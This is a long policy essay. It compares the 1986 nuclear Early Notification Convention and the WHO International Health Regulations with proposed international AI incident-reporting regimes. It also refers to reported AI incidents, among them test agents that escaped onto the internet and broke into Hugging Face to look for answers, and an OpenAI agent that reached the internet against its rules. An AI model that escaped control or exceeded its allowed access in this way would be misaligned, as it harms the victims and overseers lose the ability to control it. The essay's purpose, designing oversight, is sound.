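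The Soviet Union gave no such notice in April 1986. It broke no promise, because the guidelines were only advice on what neighbours might put into agreements with each other. Following them might not have helped Sweden anyway. In practice, a state was to notify its neighbour when a plant's emergency planning zone, the surrounding area where the authorities prepare protective measures, crossed the border. Such zones usually measure tens of kilometres. Chernobyl is hundreds of kilometres from Poland, and Sweden had no land border with the Soviet Union, but the accident spread contamination across Europe.

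After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the IAEA's members took a new interest in cooperation. According to the agency's lawyers in *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006), the members saw the benefit of a binding agreement but expected it to take a long time. So they decided to write advisory rules first, which negotiators could later turn into a treaty.

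### How governments wrote a treaty in five months

On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the explosion, the IAEA's Board of Governors asked for two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance. The drafters were to take the earlier guidelines into account (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts. The IAEA's General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The Early Notification Convention took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

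Public alarm explains some of this speed, but the negotiators also had the guidelines to start from. The convention's trigger and its list of what a notice should contain are both close to those in the guidelines. The negotiators also had a forum in the IAEA, to which both the Soviet Union and the United States belonged. Its staff could prepare drafts, and nobody had to spend months deciding where to meet or who would chair. According to the record of the final session in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the American expert said that the United States had put forward a proposal in 1981 and that other countries had not been ready for it.

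The treaty also needed only three states to accept it before it took effect, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so by signing on the first day. Argentina's expert found such a low number worrying, but it meant that slow ratification in other countries would not delay the treaty's start. Several governments offered to apply it before ratifying it. The Soviet Union ratified in December and the United States in 1988.

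The experts saved time, too, by leaving out what they could not agree on. They spent much of the four weeks on accidents with nuclear weapons, but the treaty lets each state decide whether to report those. They also adopted a trigger for reporting that several of them thought too vague.

### What the convention requires

Article 1 lists the facilities and activities that the duty covers, including nuclear reactors "wherever located", plants that make or reprocess fuel, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioactive materials used in medicine, farming, industry and research, and radioactive power sources in space. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in a commentary that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted, notes that the duty covers reactors whatever their purpose, so it applies to a submarine's reactor as well as a power station's. The duty also applies regardless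 of ownership, so if a private company runs the plant, the state with jurisdiction over the company still has to give notice.

The duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material or is likely to. Under the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as published by the Centre for International Law, the release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". Because a likely release is enough, a state may have to warn others before anything has escaped.

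Under Article 2, the state must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through it, the countries that the release may physically affect. The first notice can be very short, covering what kind of accident has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. Fuller information must follow promptly, and Article 5 lists what it should include:

- the facility involved, the known or assumed cause and how the accident may develop;
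- the make-up, quantity and height of the release;
- the weather and the results of monitoring;
- the protective measures that the state has taken or planned outside the site.

A government has to report only the facts it has at the time, and it must send updates. This lets it give notice before it is certain. But the treaty doesn't set a deadline in hours, so two governments could disagree about whether a notice that came after a day was late.

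Under Article 4, the IAEA must pass the first notice on at once to the treaty's members, its own member states and any other country at risk, and must give the fuller information to any member that asks. Article 6 requires the notifying state to answer an affected country's further questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 7 requires every party to name a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA keeps the list.

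The treaty's provisions on disputes are weak. If two governments disagree about what the treaty required and cannot settle the matter within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins. Russia, China, France and India all did so, according to the declarations listed under *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. A country that one of them failed to warn could protest but could not use this treaty to bring a case.

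Membership is nevertheless wide. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The parties include all the main operators of nuclear power stations. North Korea signed in 1986 and promised to apply the treaty provisionally, but has not ratified it.

### Who decides that a release matters

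The convention sets no radiation level above which a state must warn others. The government that had the accident decides whether the release may cross a border and whether it could matter to another country, and that government usually has the most to lose by giving a warning.

The experts in Vienna knew this. The Dutch expert pointed out that the state where the accident happened would make both judgements, at least at first. Luxembourg, Portugal and Canada complained that the threshold was imprecise. Switzerland's expert added that European governments had interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so even honest officials might disagree about which releases were significant. Italy wanted states to report every significant release, including those that did not cross a border, and refused to join the consensus on scope. When it ratified the treaty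 in 1990, it declared that the trigger for reporting was unsatisfactory.

The most practical alternative came from Switzerland's expert, who proposed that a state should have to notify others of any accident that had led it to take measures to protect its own population. The Netherlands wanted the text to include something similar, and said it would read the adopted wording as if it did. This test depends on what a government has done, which outsiders can often see, rather than on where it believes the wind will carry the release. The evacuation of Pripyat would have met the test by 2 p.m. on 27 April at the latest, some 19 hours before the discovery at Forsmark. Under the adopted wording, a Soviet official could have argued at that hour that nobody yet knew whether the release would matter abroad. The argument would have been weak, but the treaty gives nobody the power to overrule it at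 the time.

The American expert defended the text, saying that it avoided confusion over who should report in a crisis by putting the duty on the one state that would know most about the accident. Australia's expert argued for reading the vague terms with a presumption in favour of notification. Sweden's expert expected neighbouring countries to fill the gaps with their own agreements, which would set definite trigger levels. These hopes are reasonable, but a government that would rather stay silent is not obliged to fulfil them. How states have behaved since 1986 is a separate question.

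### The machinery and the treaty on assistance

The IAEA has done much to put the treaty into practice. Its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna receives notices at any hour. Since 1989 the agency has published an operations manual that explains how to send and answer them, and since 2011 governments have been able to post them on a secure website. Governments also hold drills. In May 2005, for example, officials in many countries spent two days exchanging messages about an imaginary accident at the Cernavoda power station in Romania. Such drills expose wrong telephone numbers and unclear forms before a real accident, and a duty officer who has sent a practice notice is less likely to wait for a minister's permission to send a real one.

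The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, helps officials tell the public how serious an event is. It ranks events from 1 to 7, and Chernobyl is a 7. The scale has no legal role in the convention. A country's first rating may be provisional because it takes time to work out what happened.

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), adopted on the same day, gives a government a selfish reason to report an accident. A state can ask other members or the agency for help, even if the accident began somewhere else. Members tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could spare, and they must decide promptly whether to send them. The country that asked stays in overall charge of the work on its territory and may have to pay for the help, although the helpers can waive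 the cost.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 1985 that 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire thought they might not cope alone with a major radiation accident. A government that wants foreign doctors or monitoring teams has to disclose its accident, so needing help gives it an incentive to report. That incentive is weakest for large nuclear powers that believe they can manage alone, as the Soviet Union presumably did during the first weekend after the Chernobyl accident.

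### What an AI version could do

Few writers have worked out what a comparable treaty on AI would contain. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas observe that most proposals for new international AI bodies skip the design of the treaty and rely on fairly light analogies to existing institutions, which can lead governments to copy ones that do not fit. They favour a framework convention, a broad treaty that later agreements fill in, but only if it includes specific obligations from the start on matters where states already agree. A duty to warn could plausibly be one of these obligations, because it would not require anyone to slow down or share a model, and the United States and China have already accepted in principle that they should be able to tell each other about incidents.

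Advocates of mandatory reporting have paid more attention to reporting within a country than between countries. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a domestic system based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

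This would give governments the knowledge of incidents that a treaty between states assumes they have. It would also cover some near misses, since an event can undermine a safety claim without hurting anyone. But Ortega's plan covers models that the public can already use, so as drafted it would probably have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such arguments for models they use internally too.

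With a domestic rule of this kind in place, most of the 1986 convention would clearly be useful for AI. The convention requires a country to warn any other country that may be harmed, so under an AI version the United States would have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. US officials would have had the phone number of an Australian office that answers at night, instead of a public inbox. The nuclear duty applies even when a release is only likely, so an AI version could apply once agents had escaped onto the internet, before they broke into anything.

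A rule modelled on Articles 2 and 5 would also require the staged notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest for urgent AI incidents. Officials could then cite the treaty when colleagues urged them to wait. This is a modest advantage over a voluntary channel, where someone has to argue for each warning on its merits.

The need for assistance may give countries an even stronger reason to report AI incidents than reactor accidents. The country where a server is located may be the only one with the legal power to switch it off. If escaped AI agents are using accounts on machines in four countries, the government of the country where they started needs the other three to act quickly, and it has to tell them why. Victims may also need the developer's engineers and records to find out what an intruder did. An AI treaty could therefore cover both notification and assistance, and let the same message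 serve both purposes.

### An accident without a place or a reading

The obvious objection is that an AI system, unlike a leaking reactor, may not be in a known place or give off anything that instruments can measure. A company in one country can train a model that a customer in a second runs on rented computers in a third, and the damage can appear in a fourth.

The 1986 convention already covers nuclear accidents involving ships, aircraft and spacecraft. It assigns the duty to report by jurisdiction or control, so, as Moser explains, the state that owns or registers a ship or aircraft must report an accident with its nuclear cargo, and the launching state must report one in space. Governments had in mind a Soviet satellite with a reactor on board that broke up over northern Canada in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. An AI treaty could likewise require a report from the state with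 authority over the system's operator, and also from the state where the developer is based. Two governments might then report the same incident, which the American expert in 1986 wanted to avoid for reactors, but a duplicate report does far less harm than no report at all.

This fails for models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers that make a model work, because anyone can download such a model and run it privately. The developer may not know that an incident has happened, and nobody may know who the operator is. The duty would have to fall on whichever government discovers the incident, including the victim's. In 1986, Argentina's expert regretted that the drafters had dropped a similar article, which would have required affected states to report the contamination they measured so that the IAEA could pass on the readings. That article is worth reconsidering for AI,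 because the victim often notices an AI incident first.

AI incidents have no measurable release, but this matters less for deciding when a country must warn others than the objection suggests, because the nuclear treaty sets no numerical threshold either. Officials must judge whether a release is of "radiological safety significance", and they would also have to judge whether an AI incident poses a "serious risk to another country's essential services". Nuclear officials, however, share units and decades of experience that help them make similar judgements, and officials who deal with AI mostly lack both.

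It is also harder to tell which countries are at risk. Weather forecasts show where a radioactive cloud is heading, but a flaw in widely used software exposes nearly every country at once. Under Article 4 of the nuclear treaty, the first notice goes to everyone and any member can ask for the details. Copying that rule would give a description of an unrepaired flaw to more than a hundred governments, some of which would want to exploit it. Under an AI treaty, a bare warning would need to go out widely, with the technical details kept for the countries under attack and the firms that can repair the flaw. The nuclear treaty lets a state mark information as confidential, but it was not written for a case in which the warning itself can help an attacker.

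The most serious difference is that AI incidents may be harder for other countries to detect and trace. Sweden worked out within a morning that the fallout had come from a reactor somewhere to the south-east, and every government with a nuclear power station has known since then that its neighbours will probably detect a large release. That gives governments more reason to comply with the convention than its dispute clause does. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not tell whose it was, so a government that kept quiet about a similar incident might escape discovery. A treaty on AI would need another way to detect incidents, such as company reports that regulators can check, or an international body with the right to ask questions when a government has reported nothing.

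## The case for reporting to an international body that may check

Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) can already ask a government about a rumoured outbreak, even if the government has reported nothing. The government must answer within a day. States agreed to this in 2005, after half a century of rules under which WHO mostly had to wait for governments to report outbreaks.

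### Why the older rules failed

In 1951 WHO's members adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which required governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of learning of an epidemic of plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus or relapsing fever. From 1981 the requirement covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

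A fixed list made the duty clear but left out any disease that nobody had thought of. Ebola and AIDS emerged in the following decades, and the rules did not require governments to report either. Governments also had a reason to hide the diseases that were on the list. WHO had to pass on everything it received, and *The Multilevel Dimension of Rules-Based Disease Surveillance beyond the State* (Villarreal, 2022) describes the periodic bulletins that named each reporting country and the place and time of its outbreaks. A government that reported cholera to WHO was therefore also telling its trading partners. If it did not report an outbreak, WHO had no formal power to act on what a doctor or a newspaper said.

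The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, asked for a thorough revision in 1995. The work went slowly until severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in China's Guangdong province in November 2002.

When SARS appeared, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to WHO, so China had no duty to report it. In February 2003 WHO heard of a strange contagious disease in Guangdong through an email rather than an official notice, and asked the Chinese government about it. The health ministry replied the next day that there had been 305 cases and five deaths. The reply came nearly three months after the first cases, and only because WHO had asked. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April the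 Chinese government raised its count for Beijing from 37 cases to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. By the time the outbreak ended in July, the disease had infected about 8,000 people and killed 774.

The episode gave governments a reason to finish the revision and showed them what to change. The rules had to require countries to report diseases that did not yet have a name, and to give WHO authority to use information from people other than officials. The Assembly adopted the new Health Regulations in May 2005.

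The International Health Regulations became binding under an unusual rule in WHO's constitution, by which a regulation that the World Health Assembly approves binds every member that does not opt out within a set time. The sanitary conventions of the nineteenth century had required each state to ratify, and Villarreal notes that the conferences of 1874 and 1881 failed because too few did. The Early Notification Convention also binds only the states that join it.

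### From a first case to a notice

Each country's contact point sends urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from hospitals, ports and other parts of the government. It may not be free to act alone. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British contact point seeks the health department's approval before it reports a case of a listed disease.

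To decide whether an event needs a notice, officials use a chart in Annex 2 of the regulations. An event can enter the chart in three ways:

- A single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype or SARS requires a notice at once. These four make up the always-notify list.
- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola are on a second list, along with diseases of special concern to a country or region. For these, officials must work through four questions.
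- Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, leads to the same four questions.

The government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. The old rules lacked the third route to notification. The regulations define disease as an illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", so a chemical leak or a batch of poisoned medicine can also qualify.

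One example is the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the first half of 2026. Its cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. When a laboratory confirmed the first cases, an official could have answered the four questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Is the effect on public health serious? | Yes. Ebola kills a large share of its patients and spreads to the people who care for them |
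| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Arguable. Congo has had many Ebola outbreaks, but few from this virus |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Yes. Ituri, one of the two worst-hit provinces, borders Uganda |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably. Governments closed borders and airlines cancelled flights in earlier Ebola outbreaks |

The first and third answers are enough. An official who considered another Ebola outbreak in Congo fairly ordinary would still have had to report it, so the chart works despite some disagreement. The virus did reach Uganda, and later Kenya and Nigeria. By 17 November, Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The questions still depend on words such as "serious" and "significant", and officials in different countries sometimes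 answer them differently.

The government must send the notice within 24 hours of assessing the event. The 1951 rule was stricter in this respect, because it counted from when a government learned of an epidemic. Villarreal asks how anyone could prove when officials had finished an assessment. In a compilation of proposed changes published by WHO (2023), India, the United States and New Zealand asked for the assessment to take place within 48 hours of the contact point receiving the relevant information, and Russia and Malaysia wanted a similar limit. The text that states adopted sets no time limit for the assessment.

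After the first notice, the government must keep sending WHO what it learns, including laboratory results, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. It must also report any difficulties and the support it needs, which makes the notice partly a request for help.

A government that lacks the facts to complete the chart can instead consult WHO for help in judging the evidence, without conceding that there is an emergency. The British contact point may do this when doctors strongly suspect a listed disease but the laboratory has not confirmed it.

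WHO generally does not share notices and consultations with other governments at first. It may release the information to them once it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries. It may also do so if control measures look likely to fail, if the country cannot carry them out, or if the movement of people and goods requires immediate international action. Withholding the information at first removes some of the fear that the old bulletins created. The drawback is that a neighbour may hear later than under the Early Notification Convention, which requires the IAEA to pass on the first notice at once.

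### What WHO can do when a government is silent

Neither of the other two agreements gives anyone the power to pursue a report that did not come from a government. The Health Regulations do, and WHO's staff search news reports and other sources for signs of outbreaks. In WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), Articles 9 and 10 set out what happens when they find one:

1. WHO assesses the report by ordinary epidemiological standards.
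2. It sends the government a verification request that describes the reports it wants to check. It may protect the identity of a source only where there is good reason to.
3. Within 24 hours, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and provide the public health information it has.
4. WHO offers to help assess the danger, which can include sending experts to the site.
5. If the government declines the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

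The regulations define "verification" narrowly, as information that the government itself provides to confirm the status of an event. WHO's experts cannot enter a country uninvited, search a hospital or take samples. A government could meet the deadline with little more than an acknowledgement. The request creates pressure because the government knows that WHO has another account of events and may send it to every other country.

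Other governments supply some of that second account. A state that finds an imported case must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours. In July 2026, for example, Germany told WHO that an American aid worker evacuated from Congo had Ebola (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). A government that hides an outbreak therefore runs the risk that another country will treat an infected traveller and report the case. The drafters of the nuclear treaty dropped a similar rule.

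### Declaring an emergency and restraining the response

WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general first consults the government of the country where the event is happening. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the director-general seeks advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts and then decides. The government can argue its case but cannot veto the declaration.

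When an emergency is declared, WHO issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or tracing contacts. They are not binding and lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. In the Ebola epidemic, the committee met for the third time on 17 November 2026, and the director-general kept the emergency in force the next day. WHO (2026) issued updated recommendations on 27 November.

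The regulations also try to protect a country that reports from an excessive reaction. Their stated purpose includes avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade, and WHO may not recommend a measure if a reasonably available, less restrictive one would work as well. A government may go further than WHO advises only if it has scientific grounds. If it turns back travellers or goods, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can then ask the government to reconsider but cannot force it to.

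These rules are half of a bargain in which countries promise to report early and others promise not to punish them for it. The second promise is weaker, and countries that reported outbreaks have often faced travel and trade bans anyway.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

Because of COVID-19, many governments concluded that the regulations needed changing. The United States, with forty other WHO members, proposed the first revisions in January 2022. More than 300 proposals followed, and on 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus, which took effect on 19 September 2025.

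| Matter | 2005 text | Text since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A government cannot tell whether an event qualifies | It may consult WHO | It should consult WHO, in good time |
| A government declines WHO's help in a serious event | WHO may share what it knows with other states | WHO should share it |
| Time allowed to assess an event | No limit | No limit |
| Highest level of alert | International emergency | "Pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease with wide spread and severe effects, or a high risk of both |
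| Office within each country | Contact point | Contact point and an authority to coordinate the work |
| Body that reviews how the rules are working | World Health Assembly | Also a committee of the member states, with no power to enforce |

The changes make only a modest difference to a duty to notify. "Should" is firmer than "may" but weaker than "shall". The United States and the European Union wanted a committee with more power over compliance, but they got one that advises and helps states learn from each other.

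Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, objected mainly on sovereignty grounds. *Update from the World Health Organization* counted 184 of the 197 parties as bound by the new text. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were due to join them in September 2026. The rest remain under older versions, so countries can have slightly different duties for the same event.

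*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024) records Washington's approval of the amendments. About a year later, on 18 July 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio formally rejected them, as HHS announced in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).

By then the United States was also leaving WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, and it took effect a year later. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, WHO then cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion. It had already lost about a quarter of its staff in six months. China had promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment.

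In early December 2026 the United States remains outside WHO. It may still owe WHO notices under the older regulations, because a state can be a party to them without being a member of WHO, as Liechtenstein is. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, but Trump, who ordered the withdrawal, is still president. In Geneva Health Files' *The Historic 2026 U.S. Midterms* (2026), the lawyers Lawrence Gostin and Matthew Carvalho discuss how Democrats could begin to recover American leadership in global health.

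### What an AI counterpart could do

The health model is attractive for AI mainly because it can cover events that nobody predicted. Few lawmakers would have listed "test agents break into another company to look for the answers" as a reportable incident. California's law uses defined categories of harm, and a state official concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold. Under a chart like WHO's, an American official could have answered that the event was unusual and that it might spread across borders. Those two answers would have required a notice without anyone having to settle how serious the harm was.

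A short always-notify list can sit beside the open questions. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, take the idea directly from the Health Regulations. They propose immediate escalation for three kinds of event, whatever harm has followed so far:

- an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a model's weights leave the developer's control, for instance through theft;
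- the developer loses control of the system.

The reason given is that the developer can often see such an event but not its consequences, which happen in places it does not monitor. By the time harm is confirmed, it may be too late to prevent it. The scheme also has a lower category, an alert, which can cover a near miss that exposes a weakness others may share.

Confidential consultation could help with early signs that people tend to dismiss. If a US office had known of the two warning signs that OpenAI failed to connect in May and July, it could have described them to an international body without declaring an emergency. Such a body might recognise a pattern after hearing of three similar events from different countries, even if each event meant little to the company that saw it.

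The power to ask questions would matter most when a government had said nothing. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, an AI body with WHO's powers could have asked the leading AI countries' governments whether any of their developers had lost control of a system, and expected an initial reply by the 18th. That might have led OpenAI to investigate a day or two sooner than it says it did, but only if the US government had passed the question on quickly and OpenAI had searched the right records.

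The procedure would need some adjustment for AI. WHO writes to the country where the outbreak is happening, but an AI body would often know where the victim was and not where the system came from, so it would have to ask several governments at once. Most would truthfully answer that they knew of nothing, and a government that was hiding something could give the same answer.

An AI treaty should also have a version of the health rule against overreaction. A government that admits its companies lost control of an AI system may fear that other countries will ban those companies' products altogether. The admission would be a little easier if other countries promised to limit restrictions to the system involved and to give reasons for any wider ones. That promise would be about as hard to enforce as the rule is in health.

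### Standing and penalties

No AI body has anything like WHO's standing. WHO dates from 1948, has nearly every state as a member and can adopt rules that bind its members by default. Health ministries deal with it regularly over vaccines, laboratory tests and advice, so they have reasons to stay on good terms with it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI writes assessments but cannot demand answers from governments. A new body would need the two countries with the most advanced AI systems to grant it authority, and the White House has already made clear that it dislikes global governance.

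Funding could be a further difficulty. WHO had to shrink after its largest funder left. An AI body that relied on the United States and China for both money and information would take a considerable risk each time it sent one of them a verification request. Raising money from many smaller contributors would reduce the financial risk, but the information would still come from a few countries.

Critics also point out that the Health Regulations carry no penalty. A state that breaks them violates international law, but Villarreal finds no sanctions in the text and notes that governments have mostly discarded proposals to add them. States can take a dispute to mediation and then, if they agree, to arbitration. No state has ever brought a case over a failure to report an outbreak. The only dispute a state has started, under the older rules, was about excessive restrictions by other countries.

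European Union law has a stronger version. If a member state fails to share outbreak information that EU rules require, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. That works because 27 governments have already accepted the court's authority. The United States and China are very unlikely to accept such a court for AI.

A penalty might do harm anyway, because it would give a government that has already missed the deadline one more reason to keep hiding the event. Supporters of the health model can fairly reply that governments respond to other pressures, above all the prospect that WHO will find out and tell everyone. The strength of that pressure depends on how much WHO can learn without the government's help, which the first weeks of COVID-19 tested severely. Still, an outbreak puts patients in hospitals and infected travellers on planes, and some of the doctors who treat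 them will talk. When an AI system gets out of control inside a company's own network, the only evidence may be in the company's logs. A government that has never seen those logs can truthfully answer a verification request within the day by saying it knows of no incident.

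## The case for voluntary sharing first

Some of the people who take AI incidents most seriously want governments, companies and other users of AI to start exchanging reports voluntarily, rather than copy any of the three older agreements now. Whether any reporting should be mandatory would be decided later, after some experience. Supporters of this approach can point to the IAEA's 1985 nuclear guidelines, which were not binding but gave the drafters of the 1986 treaty a text to work from.

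### Why not a duty now

A duty to notify needs a trigger that officials in different countries understand in the same way, and no such trigger exists for AI. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found "no operational criteria" for deciding when an incident needs more than a national response. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions first among the problems it identifies.

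There is no agreed definition of an AI "incident". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets many policy standards, counts an event as an incident only if it leads to harm, such as an injury, a disrupted power grid or a violation of human rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard" (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Elmgren and Koh, who proposed a US–China channel, would count only events that call for an urgent, large-scale response. When one of OpenAI's agents broke the rules in May 2026 by reaching the internet, that was probably a hazard under the OECD's definition and probably wouldn't count under Elmgren and Koh's. A treaty would have to pick one meaning, and governments might be stuck with it, as they were for half a century with the short list of diseases in the old health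 rules.

Secrecy is another worry, because a description of how a system failed also helps competitors and attackers. The OECD's reporting form has an optional entry for the steps that reproduce an incident. That entry would be the most useful part of the report both to an engineer repairing a similar product and to a criminal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a fierce rivalry between the two countries, with accusations of AI theft. In a voluntary scheme, a sender who distrusts the recipient can leave out the sensitive part. A treaty could include confidentiality rules, but the sender would have to rely on a rival to keep them.

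A negotiated duty might also stall. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, want to keep the US–China talks on AI risk from becoming a negotiation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), they warn against trading concessions, such as the United States allowing China better chips if China restricts its open-source models. They cite a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

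The older agreements are mixed evidence of how long a negotiation would take. The nuclear treaty took five months and the revision of the health rules took ten years, and both needed a disaster to speed them up.

Another argument for voluntary sharing is that it could build a habit of talking. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need this habit before they face an emergency. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) summarises an article by Daniel Castro, who thinks the two countries can share incident reports without shared laws or aligned regulation. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, made a similar point about countries in general in September 2026.

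### Four schemes

In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (*PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, AsiaOne, 2026). The OECD already has a reporting framework and a public monitor of incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange would involve only the United States and China. On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

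| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | What it covers | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Governments, businesses and other users of AI | Participating countries | Serious failures and near misses, even if no existing rule requires a report | Members, incident categories, content of reports, secure means of exchange, starting date |
| OECD framework | Anyone who knows of an event, including victims and developers | The OECD's monitor, or a national authority that adopts the form | AI incidents and hazards | Which authorities will use it, and what they do with a report |
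| MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange | Technical experts in US and Chinese agencies | Each other | Ways of testing for and reducing a few grave risks; perhaps urgent events | Which agencies take part; whether to add urgent calls |
| Manchester Compact | For negotiation | For negotiation | Disclosure of risks and incidents, among other subjects | Nearly everything |

Wong began by observing that most of what the world knows about the safety of the strongest models comes from the companies that build them. But users run into failures too. If a bank's AI agent nearly sends a large payment to the wrong account, the developer may never hear about it, and because nobody has lost money, probably no law requires the bank to tell anyone. Wong compared this with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The countries that joined would agree on categories, try out an exchange,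 find the practical difficulties and "build confidence before considering a wider framework".

Wong made the proposal on 28 October at an online meeting hosted by Finland and Norway and attended by 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong said that participation should be voluntary and that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. The hosts replied in a joint statement that interested countries would continue at expert level. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), they gave no timetable and did not say whether the pilot would go ahead.

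Wong leaves room for going beyond voluntary sharing. In September he had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which leaders asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China signed. A pilot built on users' reports could still cover failures of American and Chinese models, because people in Singapore and Oslo use them. It would be much less effective at capturing accidents inside a developer's own network, because outsiders hear about those only if the damage reaches them.

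The OECD framework is the most finished of the four. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible entries for a report from four existing sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29 criteria. A reporter has to fill in only seven:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system was involved;
- who is reporting;
- supporting material;
- the severity of the event;
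- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the system and the name of its developer are all optional on the form. That would be odd in an emergency notice, but it suits victims, who may not know all these details. Hugging Face could have completed the form before it knew whose agents had broken in.

A common form makes reports from different countries comparable, and Perset and colleagues intend it for both mandatory and voluntary schemes. It specifies what a report should contain, but whoever adopts it has to decide on deadlines, contact points and follow-up. When the framework came out in March 2025, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor found its cases by searching the news. It could show patterns in what journalists had uncovered, but it had the large limitation that it couldn't warn a government about anything still secret. The OECD planned to let people submit reports directly,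 which would also show whether they were willing to.

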